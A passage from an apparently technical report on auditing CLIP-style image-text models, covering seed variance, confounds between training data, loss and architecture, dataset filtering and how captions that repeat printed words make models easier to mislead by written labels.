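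Simple changes to the image also had large effects. Drawing an 8-by-8 grid of lines over an intact region raised the smaller model's rate from 19 to 72 per cent and the larger model's from 44 to 55 per cent. Heavy blurring raised both to about 84 per cent. The four-text description reduced these effects but did not remove them all. When the researchers scrambled the regions' spatial frequencies, which destroys shapes without leaving tile edges, the larger model still labelled 58 per cent of them human, compared with 36 per cent of the intact regions. Differences in how auditors resize, crop or compress images could therefore affect their results, though the study did not test those operations.

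One tendency seems to belong to the models rather than the controls. In the text space of both CLIP models, "a face" lies closer to "a human face" than to any other category. The margin is wider in the larger model, which also labels more illusory faces human. Chen and colleagues suggest that web captions mostly use "face" for people's faces, so the models learn the two ideas together. They didn't examine the captions, so this is still a plausible guess.

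The same controls would be easy to add to an audit of artworks. Scoring a blank patch on Boisnard's political axis would show how far each model favours one of the two texts when no artwork is present. Shuffling the tiles of the African mask photographs would test the study's most durable finding. If SigLIP's scores stayed high, the cause would be colour, texture or the style of the photographs rather than anything the model had learned about masks.

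## What it takes to attribute a difference to data, objective or architecture

Suppose SigLIP still scored the African masks as political after an auditor had added every control described so far. The difference from OpenAI's model would then be real, but nobody would know what caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to determine how a model's recognition profile would differ if its developers had replaced one ingredient and kept everything else the same.

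Let *Y*(*d*, *o*, *a*, *s*) be the profile of a model trained on data *d* with objective *o*, architecture *a* and random seed *s*. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order in which training presents the examples. For a softmax model, the effect of replacing data source W with data source L is

$$\Delta_{\text{data}}=\mathbb{E}_s\big[Y(L,\text{softmax},a,s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_s\big[Y(W,\text{softmax},a,s)\big]$$

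where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over many seeds. "The effect of the data" therefore means nothing until someone says which data replace which. The effect also holds only for one setting of the other ingredients, and could be larger or smaller with a sigmoid loss.

Two released models rarely provide both terms of this formula. SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP differ in data, loss, text encoder size, input resolution, tokenizer and length of training. Covering every combination of these six differences would take 2⁶ = 64 models, of which these are two.

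*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a comparison of released models can be. It compares CLIP with DINO, which trains an image encoder without captions by matching its outputs for altered views of the same image. Training processed 12.8 billion examples for the released CLIP and 384 million for the released DINO. Liu and colleagues then trained both methods from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same ViT-B/16 network, for 20 passes through the data. They scored each encoder by linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the frozen encoder's embeddings.

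| Accuracy (%) | Released CLIP | Released DINO | CLIP's lead | Retrained CLIP | Retrained DINO | CLIP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | +3.4 | 65.8 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | +6.5 | 78.7 | 80.7 | −2.0 |
| Bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | +3.9 | 52.3 | 43.0 | +9.3 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | +19.6 | 74.7 | 54.1 | +20.6 |

CLIP's lead disappeared on ImageNet and flowers, stayed on cars, and more than doubled on birds. A reader could not have predicted these changes from the left half of the table.

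### A two-by-two example

The simplest design that can separate two ingredients trains a model for every combination of them. The recognition scores below are invented.

| | Softmax loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data W | 60 | 55 |
| Data L | 48 | 35 |

Someone who has only the model trained on data W with softmax and the model trained on data L with sigmoid sees a gap of 25 points, but can't tell how much of it comes from the data. Replacing the data first lowers the score from 60 to 48, and replacing the loss then lowers it to 35, so the data account for 12 points and the loss for 13. Replacing the loss first lowers the score from 60 to 55, and replacing the data then lowers it to 35, so the data account for 20 points and the loss for 5. Both calculations are correct, but they give different splits because changing the data lowers the score by 12 points under softmax and by 20 under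 sigmoid.

That difference of 8 is the interaction, the part of the drop that appears only when both changes are made. Changing the data alone lowers the score by 12 points and changing the loss alone lowers it by 5, for a sum of 17. One way to divide the interaction between them is to average each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made, a rule game theorists call the Shapley value. It assigns (12 + 20)/2 = 16 points to the data and (5 + 13)/2 = 9 to the loss. These add up to 25 only because the rule gives half of the interaction to each. Neither figure describes an actual replacement, and a paper that reported only these two averages would hide that.

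Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale used to compare scores. If a new loss cut one model's score from 60 to 30 and another's from 40 to 20, the drops would differ in points, but both scores would have halved.

Interactions do occur in this family of models. *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that certain training signals affected vision transformers differently from convolutional networks, an older type of image network. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) tested 30 combinations of image and text encoder in CLIP models trained on sets of 3 million and 12 million captioned images. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance fell once the text encoder passed a certain size, but this drop disappeared when the text encoder's weight decay, a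 setting that keeps a network's parameters small, was increased. Whether a larger text encoder hurt performance therefore depended on the weight decay. This could matter for the artwork audit too, because SigLIP's text encoder is about three times as large as CLIP's, although overfitting of this kind is less likely with billions of images than with 12 million.

### How much changes when only the seed changes

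Suppose that each number in the invented table comes from one training run, and that runs differing only in their seed have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx 4.2$$

The gap of 5 between the losses on data W is only 1.2 times the standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The gap of 12 between the datasets under softmax is 2.8 times the standard deviation, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 comparisons. So only the gap of 12 is good evidence of an effect.

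The interaction combines all four runs, so its standard deviation is 6, and an estimate of 8 is also within the noise. Each averaged effect is half the sum of two differences and has a standard deviation of only 3, so the estimated 9-point effect of the loss is three standard deviations from zero. This lower noise is a practical reason to run all four combinations even when the interaction is of no interest.

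Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4 to 85.9 per cent. For each network, they measured the distance between its internal responses to every pair of 1,000 test images, then compared these distances across networks. In the final layer, two networks shared on average only 44 per cent of the variance in distances. Training on entirely different images of the same categories reduced agreement between networks by about as much as changing the seed.

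The networks disagreed mostly about individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses within each category, the networks shared 88 per cent of the variance. If CLIP models behave similarly, a finding about the average position of fifteen masks would be more reliable than one about a single Vermeer. The amount of disagreement may not carry over, though. Copies of AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, shared 62 per cent in the layer where they agreed least.

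More recent work measures the spread in scores. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) reports 50 runs each of three networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For CLIP, Char and colleagues trained two of their architectures with three seeds. *KALE* (2026), which presents a method for aligning CLIP with a successor of DINO, reports seven runs of one configuration. Those runs also differed in how far the learning rate fell by the end of training, so their spread isn't due to seeds alone.

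| Source | Models | Outcome | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* | Fine-tuned networks | ImageNet accuracy | About 0.1 |
| *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* | ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | 0.27 |
| Same | ViT-Tiny | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | 0.44 |
| Same | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | 0.69 |
| Char and colleagues | Two CLIP architectures | Average of 30 zero-shot tasks | 0.27 and 0.40 |
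| *KALE* | Adapted CLIP | Average of 11 zero-shot tasks | 0.41 |
| Same | Adapted CLIP | Two single tasks, including counting objects (linear probing) | 4.3 and 5.3 |

In the CLIP rows, an average over many tasks is stable to within half a point, while a single task can vary ten times as much. Recognition profiles consist of single results, so the invented figure of 3 points is plausible for one category of image but far too high for a benchmark average. The CLIP figures are rough, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value from half to six times the estimate.

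How much a result varies across seeds can depend even more on the outcome measured than on the network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often software can prove that no small change to an input alters a network's answer, and found that this rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds. In language models, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more across three seeds than scores on a standard knowledge test. The same bias could be close to zero with some seeds and strong with others. A score for how political a painting is would probably be more like those bias scores than like ImageNet accuracy.

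A standard deviation is sometimes the wrong way to summarize variation between runs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models to judge whether two shapes were the same. All runs of a model started from the same weights and differed only in how training batched the examples. In one configuration, four of five runs generalized well to unfamiliar kinds of images, but the fifth did much worse on all three tests. Anyone comparing two single runs could have mistaken the gap for an effect of the training data.

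A difference smaller than the variation between runs can still be real. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) compared two ways of training a small classifier and found a difference of 0.445 points, a third of the standard deviation between runs. Two runs of the same method typically differed by 1.67 points. Yet the confidence interval for the effect excluded zero, because the study averaged three seeds and compared the methods on ten matched splits of the data. A hard split is hard for both methods, so its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

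Showing that a change makes no meaningful difference takes even more runs. In equivalence testing, researchers choose a margin, say 2 points, and must show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, even an observed difference of zero would need about 13 runs of each model (for a 90 per cent interval). *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) draws on 1,000 seeds of one network small enough to train that often. It also separates out a second source of noise, the limited number of test images, which adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* to a share *p* measured on *m* images. With 301 artworks and a share near one half, that gives a standard deviation of 2.9 points, though part of it cancels when both models are tested on the same works.

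Training large CLIP models with several seeds usually takes too much compute. One run at the largest scale in *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) took 81 hours on 512 processors. Checking whether a difference recurs at several model sizes takes less compute. In tests by Cherti and colleagues, models trained on LAION-400M, an earlier LAION set about the same size as WIT, beat OpenAI's at naming car models by 20, 19 and 12 points at three sizes. On handwritten digits, they were 11 points behind at the smallest size, 14 ahead at the next and level at the largest. Seed variation is very unlikely to explain the result for cars, but it may well explain the one for digits.

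### What has to match

Averaging over more runs can remove the noise from random seeds, but it can't remove a confound. The hardest confounds in this field come from quantities that a researcher can't hold fixed at the same time.

Dataset size and training length are the most familiar case. Gadre and colleagues list a ViT-L/14 that reached 72.8 per cent on ImageNet after seeing 13 billion examples from LAION-400M, counting repeats. The same number of examples from LAION-2B, which is almost six times as large, gave 73.1 per cent, and 34 billion examples from LAION-2B (32 billion by the model card) gave 75.2. Most of the gain therefore came with the longer training. But on image search, Cherti and colleagues found almost no improvement when they extended training on the smaller set. The benefit of more data and the benefit of longer training therefore depend on each other, which is another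 interaction.

OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP nearly tie on ImageNet, but OpenCLIP had seen about two and a half times as many examples. At 13 billion examples each, OpenAI's model leads by 2.4 points.

Gadre and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of datasets should not require them to be the same size. A curator starts with a pool of candidates and decides how strictly to filter it, so the final size is part of what the curator chose. They instead fix the pool and the number of examples seen in training. With a budget of 12.8 billion examples, a set of 6.4 billion pairs gets two passes and a set of 3.2 billion gets four. This shows which filter makes the best use of a given pool and budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the images' source, because training on the smaller set also involves more repetition. LAION-400M is a better match than LAION-2B for isolating the effect of source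 in a comparison with WIT, because it is about the same size as WIT.

Training two models on the same number of examples does not guarantee equal computation either. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which adds a second loss for writing captions. At the L/14 size, MaMMUT takes about a fifth more computation per example. They fitted curves to many smaller runs and predicted that, after 12.8 billion examples each, MaMMUT would reach 82.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and CLIP 79.6. With only as much computation as CLIP, MaMMUT could train on 10.6 billion examples, and its predicted lead would shrink from 2.4 points to 2.0.

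The amount of computation had a larger effect. CLIP was ahead in the smaller runs, but MaMMUT overtook it at a similar amount of computation on all three datasets that Nezhurina and colleagues tried. A careful comparison at only one amount of computation could therefore have favoured either method. The comparison also doesn't isolate the objective, because MaMMUT writes captions and so needs extra layers to connect its text network to the image.

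Developers choose hyperparameters, such as batch size and learning rate, before training. Keeping everything else the same could mean using the same hyperparameter values or choosing them with the same care. Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss worked best with batches of about 32,000 and the softmax loss with batches of about 98,000, so a comparison at 32,000 alone would favour the sigmoid. Nezhurina and colleagues searched for good values separately for each run. Gadre and colleagues kept the values fixed at each scale, and checked that changing the batch size and number of steps hardly affected the ranking of datasets. Both approaches are sounder than tuning one's own method and running its rival with borrowed settings.

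When training data are private, outside researchers can't train a model with every combination of dataset and loss. OpenAI's model was trained on WIT with a softmax loss, and SigLIP on WebLI with a sigmoid loss, so the two differ in both data and loss. Zhai and colleagues trained softmax models on WebLI for their own tests, but at a smaller size. Training a sigmoid model on WIT would require OpenAI's private images.

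Public datasets have a milder version of the problem, because they are lists of web addresses and the images at those addresses disappear. Nezhurina and colleagues found about 30 per cent of the links dead in a cleaned re-release of LAION-2B. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports that only 119 million of the 128 million pairs in one DataComp pool could still be downloaded. Repeating a published experiment on the remaining pairs gave an average score of 36.4 per cent instead of 37.3, and the paper attributes such differences mainly to the missing images. This gap of 0.9 points between two copies of nominally the same dataset is about twice the standard deviation that Char and colleagues measured between seeds.

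*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares 35 models, all trained on ImageNet. This holds the training images fixed while architecture and objective vary, but it excludes the CLIP family.

### Training data chosen by earlier models

Even with complete access, "data" combines two ingredients, a pool of image-text pairs and the filter applied to it. For most public CLIP models, the filter was OpenAI's CLIP. LAION kept English pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 in its first set and 0.28 in LAION-2B. According to Hong and colleagues, LAION-5B began with 50 billion pairs, so the filter discarded almost nine in ten.

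Suppose a museum's photograph of a mask has an accurate caption that uses the mask's local name. If OpenAI's model never learned that name, the pair might score 0.22, and LAION's filter would remove it. OpenCLIP then never trains on the pair, so it may not learn the name either. The next model's training data can thus lack examples of things the first model fails to recognize. Hong and colleagues found that the filter excluded pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries at higher rates. Their evidence covers only what the filter removes, and training runs would be needed to show whether the next model's profile changes accordingly.

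DataComp-1B depends on OpenAI's CLIP in three ways. Gadre and colleagues used its embeddings to train the classifier that removes explicit images. They then kept the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Finally, they sorted the images into 100,000 groups by their CLIP embeddings and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures. This last step accounts for part of the advantage that a model trained on DataComp-1B has on ImageNet. They also blurred the faces they detected, so if a DataComp model and a LAION model respond differently to faces, the cause might be the blurring rather than how the images were collected. DFN replaces OpenAI's CLIP with a network trained for filtering, so a model still chooses the data. In a survey of released models, Ghate and colleagues found that such filtering was associated with stronger social bias.

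This makes the causal question harder to state. If OpenAI had gathered WIT with different search queries, its CLIP would have scored web images differently, and LAION would have kept different image-text pairs. OpenCLIP would then have a different profile, even though it never trained on WIT. So when OpenAI's model and OpenCLIP agree about an artwork, their judgments are not independent evidence.

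Researchers can separate the effect of the pool from that of the filter by changing one at a time. Gadre and colleagues applied LAION-2B's filter to their own pool and trained on 130 million pairs from each source. The pool made little difference. ImageNet accuracy was 55.3 per cent with their pool and 55.7 with LAION-2B, and the averages over all tasks were 50.1 and 48.9 respectively. However, both pools come from Common Crawl, so the result is little evidence of how a collection as different as WIT or WebLI would compare.

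### Whether captions belong to the data or the objective

In the comparison of CLIP with DINO, both models trained on the same images, but only CLIP had the captions. Liu and colleagues count the captions as part of the supervision, so they attribute CLIP's 20-point lead on car models to "language supervision". Someone who counts captions as data could object that the two models did not have the same data, because a caption that names a car's make and model gave CLIP information that DINO never received.

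Both descriptions fit the experiment, which had to change the captions and the loss together because DINO's loss doesn't use captions. The captions therefore can't be separated from the objective in a comparison between CLIP and an image-only method. Within the CLIP family, every loss uses captions, so researchers can change the captions while keeping the images and the loss the same, and it makes more sense to count the captions as data. Zhai and colleagues made a crude change of this kind when they replaced some of the captions with random text under both losses.

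The architecture also slightly affects how much of a caption a model uses. The released SigLIP models take at most 64 tokens of a caption, while the CLIP models that Char and colleagues trained take 77. The end of a long caption can therefore reach one model and not the other, even when both are trained on identical files.

The distinction matters for explanations like Boisnard's, that OpenAI's model learned to associate Kosuth's neon works with light because the captions contained the word "neon". The direct test would be to keep every photograph, delete the word from the captions and train the model again. Training on a different collection of photographs wouldn't test the explanation.

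## Training runs that change only the data

Outside researchers can use public data to run experiments that change only the images or captions and keep the network, loss and training schedule fixed. They can't do the same with OpenAI's private captions, for example by deleting the word "neon" and training the model again. Some of the best-known early experiments on public data tried to explain why CLIP coped so well with unfamiliar pictures.

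### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set that researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. Conventional classifiers typically lose 12 points of accuracy on it, whereas OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP also held up better on sketches, artworks and objects in odd positions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

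Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so CLIP might look robust merely because it is accurate. Fang and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness:

$$r(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{unfamiliar}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The curve β gives the accuracy expected on the unfamiliar pictures from a conventional classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as model *f*. Suppose conventional classifiers that score 60 per cent on ImageNet score 30 per cent on sketches. A CLIP model that scores 60 per cent on ImageNet and 45 per cent on sketches then has an effective robustness of 15 points on sketches. The measure describes a recognition profile because it compares models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs.

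| Possible cause | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | Accuracy fell, effective robustness stayed the same |
| Captions in training | Same images, with captions or with class labels | Similar effective robustness |
| Prompts in testing | Over 100 combinations of phrasings and class names, some with random words | No more gain than from mixing in random guesses |
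| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive methods on ImageNet | Little or no gain |
| Kind of images | ImageNet compared with photographs from Flickr | Higher effective robustness with Flickr |

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so they could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. They called this dataset ImageNet-Captions and trained the same convolutional network, a ResNet-50, on it either as part of a CLIP model or as a classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

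| Training | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Artworks | Sketches | Odd positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr captions | All | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| CLIP, template captions | All | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Classifier | All | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

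The CLIP model with Flickr captions scores between the two small classifiers on ImageNet. On the unfamiliar pictures it does about as well as they do, a little worse on sketches and a little better on objects in odd positions. Captions therefore gave it no general advantage. The training setups weren't perfectly matched, since the classifiers made 90 passes through the data with one optimiser and the CLIP models made 32 with another.

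For the row with template captions, Fang and colleagues kept the images and the loss but replaced each Flickr caption with a sentence such as "A photo of a payphone". Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5 to 50.5 per cent, but effective robustness did not improve.

The remaining test used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the unfamiliar sets. A second network learned from the same photographs without captions, by matching altered views of each image. It was then fine-tuned as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, and scored 35.7 and 18.8 per cent. Both models had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, so the gain came from the photographs and hardly depended on how the model used the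 text.

This is good evidence that the choice of images matters more than the other four candidates, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's model in particular. No ImageNet-Captions model came close to its robustness, and Fang and colleagues couldn't train on WIT, so they reached their conclusion about OpenAI's model partly by elimination. They also attribute robustness to the "more diverse" training distribution, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways, and none of the runs varied diversity alone.

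### Six sources and their mixtures

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, extended the comparison to six sources. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on 5 to 15 million pairs from Flickr (YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, LAION, and Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with cleaned captions. (The Wikipedia set is also called WIT, but it has nothing to do with OpenAI's.)

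No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects in odd positions. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on artworks. On ImageNetV2 all six followed the same trend, so a researcher who tested only on that set would have concluded that the source made no difference to robustness.

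A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate result, and changing the proportions shifted the model's robustness smoothly from one source's profile to the other's.

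Nguyen and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how well source A's signal lines up with the ordinary test and the unfamiliar one. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ do the same for source B. After a standard transformation of the accuracies, a model's result on the unfamiliar test is a fixed multiple of its result on the ordinary test. This multiple is $a_2/a_1$ for source A and $b_2/b_1$ for source B. For a mixture with a share *w* of source A, it is

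$$\frac{w\,a_2+(1-w)\,b_2}{w\,a_1+(1-w)\,b_1}$$

which always lies between the other two when all four numbers are positive. If source A has 0.6 and 0.3 and source B has 0.6 and 0.6, the multiples are 0.5 and 1, and an equal mixture gives 0.75. CLIP is not a linear classifier, but its measured behaviour follows the same pattern.

The same simple model also applies to filtering. If a more robust model chooses which examples to keep, the new model's multiple moves towards the filtering model's but can't pass it. This would help explain why LAION's filter, which used OpenAI's CLIP, produced good training data. It also suggests that such a filter transfers part of the filtering model's profile to the new model.

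Mixing data sources can still raise accuracy while diluting robustness. Gadre and colleagues added four of these sources to a filtered subset of the DataComp pool, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 4.3 points.

### Fixed recipes for comparing datasets

DataComp turned this kind of experiment into a public benchmark. In its main track, participants choose image-text pairs from a common pool and train with the same code at one of four scales. The smallest scale uses a ViT-B/32 and 12.8 million training examples, and the largest uses a ViT-L/14 and 12.8 billion. Participants then evaluate their models on the same 38 tests.

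Gadre and colleagues tested two filters that produced models with similar average scores but different strengths. One kept English captions of more than two words, attached to images that were not too small or too elongated. The other kept English captions that contained the name of an ImageNet category. Each left about 300 million pairs. After 1.28 billion training examples, the models averaged 45.8 and 46.6 per cent respectively over the 38 tests. The model trained with the category-name filter scored higher on ImageNet (56.1 per cent against 51.6) but lower on matching images with captions (35.2 per cent against 48.0). Perhaps a caption that names one object is enough for ImageNet, while matching requires captions that describe whole scenes. The gap in matching may also depend on scale or on something peculiar to one run, because with a smaller network and a tenth of the examples, the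 two filters led to scores of 25.1 and 24.9 per cent for matching images with captions.

MetaCLIP's developers also kept OpenAI's network and training settings and changed only how they assembled the data. They matched web captions against a long list of search queries, then evened out the number of captions per query. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this step as resampling the data so that the distribution of keywords is closer to uniform. If "dog" matches a million captions and "aardvark" a thousand, the dataset keeps all the aardvark captions but only a fraction of the dog captions. MetaCLIP 2 (2025) extends the method to other languages.

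The choice of topics in a training set can drastically change a model's performance profile. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) presents EntityNet, a set of 33 million images gathered using a database of things and their relations. A ViT-B/32 trained on it scored 61.5 per cent on ImageNet, close to the 63.4 per cent of OpenAI's model of that size. On iNaturalist 2019, a test with 1,010 species of plants, animals and fungi, it scored 38.3 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's training run used about 22 times as much computation, but that favours OpenAI's model, so it can't explain the EntityNet model's lead on species.

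Nezhurina and colleagues compared DataComp-1B, the re-released LAION-2B and a DFN set on more equal terms. Dead links had reduced the LAION and DFN sets to about 1.4 billion pairs, the same size as DataComp-1B. Across many model sizes and training lengths, models trained on DataComp did better on ImageNet than those trained on LAION, but slightly worse at image search on COCO. Models trained on DFN did best on both. However, the model that filtered the DFN data had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and COCO, so the benchmarks on which DFN led had also influenced which pairs it contained. The datasets ranked in the same order for CLIP and MaMMUT.

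*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) had an AI agent, Claude Code, choose the training data for the smallest DataComp task. Only 8.77 million of the pool's 12.8 million image-text pairs could still be downloaded. The agent writes a filter, submits the selected pairs for training, sees the benchmark score and revises the filter. Each cycle takes about four hours on one H100 processor. This process improves the average score across the benchmark's tests, but it gives the agent no feedback on traits those tests don't measure.

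### Reading the text inside images

One such trait is how strongly a model responds to words printed in a picture. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) traced it from training data to model behaviour in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion LAION-2B images and compared the words it found with the captions.

About 55 per cent of the images contained text. In 61 per cent of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. The paper's introduction gives this share as over 90 per cent, which is inconsistent with the paper's own counts. Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat text from the image "parrot captions". Typical examples are the captions of book covers, posters and advertisements, which often give the printed title or slogan.

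LAION's filter was more likely to keep such pairs. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave images containing text an average cosine similarity of 0.336 to their captions. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text, the average fell to 0.297. Painting over similarly shaped areas elsewhere in the images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. The filter's cutoff was 0.28, so printed text could raise a pair's score enough to get it into the dataset.

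They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B, using the same settings each time. A ViT-B trained on 12 million randomly selected image-caption pairs scored 31.4 per cent on ImageNet. With the same number of pairs, it scored 37.0 per cent when none of the training images contained text and 12.9 per cent when all of them did.

That comparison changes more than the text, because images with text also tend to show different things. A further set of 3 million pairs, in which every image contained text but no caption repeated any of the words, helps to separate these effects. A ViT-B trained on this set scored 13.2 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as the 13.1 per cent from a random 3 million pairs. When at least 30 per cent of each caption's words appeared in the image, the score was 2.9 per cent. Text in the images therefore did little harm unless the captions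 repeated it.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with BLIP, an image-text model that can also answer questions, to see whether the models had learned to read. They trained it on each selection and then fine-tuned it for each task. The table gives the percentage of questions BLIP answered correctly and the percentage of captions for which it ranked the right image first in a search.

| 3 million training pairs | Questions about scenes | Questions about printed text | Search, everyday photographs | Search, images with text |
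|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1 | 15.4 | 48.9 | 56.3 |
| No text in images | 71.2 | 13.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 |
| Text in every image | 68.9 | 19.1 | 42.9 | 70.1 |
| Text in every image, captions repeat none | 71.1 | 14.0 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| Text in every image, captions at least half repeated words | 67.0 | 19.6 | 35.9 | 65.2 |

The model in the fourth row was trained only on images containing text, yet it read almost as poorly as the model trained on images without text. It scored as well on ordinary scenes as the model trained on random data. Training on images of text was not enough to teach reading unless the captions repeated the words. However, the images also differ between rows, which could explain some of the difference in reading. A stricter test would use the same images throughout and change only the captions.

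### When the printed word is wrong

A model that has learned to read may identify an object by the label attached to it instead of by the object itself. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They tested 99 models on 1,162 of these photographs, with the object and the word as the two possible answers. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower when the word was visible than when the researchers covered it with the colour of the note.

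Seven of the models use DataComp's fixed recipe, a ViT-B/16 trained on 1.28 billion examples from the same pool, and differ only in the filter applied to that pool. The ImageNet figures come from Gadre and colleagues, and the others from Westerhoff and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Filter | Scores the match of image and caption? | ImageNet | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
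| None | No | 45.9 | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| Language, caption length, image size | No | 51.6 | 98.6 | 90.1 |
| Caption names an ImageNet category | No | 56.1 | 98.4 | 91.8 |
| Image resembles ImageNet pictures | No | 57.2 | 98.5 | 91.0 |
| LAION-2B's filter | Yes | 55.3 | 97.6 | 79.2 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | Yes | 57.8 | 98.5 | 71.2 |
| Top 30% and resembles ImageNet | Yes | 63.1 | 98.2 | 80.1 |

The three filters that used a CLIP score produced the three models most easily misled. The same three models also did worst on two other collections of misleading labels. The filter based on resemblance to ImageNet also used OpenAI's CLIP, but only to compare images with one another, and its model resisted the misleading words. This suggests that filtering by how well an image matches its caption is what makes the models easier to mislead. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this happens because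 a CLIP score rewards captions that repeat words printed in the image. Neither team counted these parrot captions in the seven training sets, so this explanation is an inference.

The effect of the CLIP score appeared again in DataComp's largest runs, which trained a ViT-L/14 on 12.8 billion examples. Accuracy with the word visible was 74.7 per cent without a filter and 57.6 per cent when the training data was limited to the top 30 per cent by CLIP score. LAION's filter no longer made a difference at this scale, as accuracy with it was 74.9 per cent.

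The findings of the two studies seem to conflict on which released model depends more on text. Lin and colleagues conclude that OpenCLIP does, because it gave pictures of printed words an average cosine of 0.368 with those words, against 0.317 for OpenAI's model, but raw cosines from different models aren't comparable. When Westerhoff and colleagues made models of the same size choose between word and object, OpenAI's model was right in 60.8 per cent of cases and OpenCLIP in 74.7 per cent. The tests also measure different things, because a model may read words well and still give more weight to the object.

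This trait may also explain Boisnard's neon result. Joseph Kosuth's neon works usually consist of written words, and one of them spells out its own title, *Five Words in Green Neon*. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranked four of his works among the brightest. The same model's score fell from 99.1 to 40.1 per cent when Westerhoff and colleagues left the misleading word visible. It may have ranked Kosuth's works highly by reading the word "neon" rather than recognising glowing tubes. Blurring the letters while keeping their colour and brightness would be a simple test that requires no retraining.

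### From caption statistics to recognition

A model can learn a feature only if it appears in the training images, and how often it appears matters. The EntityNet paper includes a model trained only on the dataset's 10 million images of living things. This model scored higher than the one trained on the whole set on iNaturalist 2019 (49.3 against 38.3 per cent) but lower on ImageNet's 590 categories of non-living things (30.9 against 57.9 per cent).

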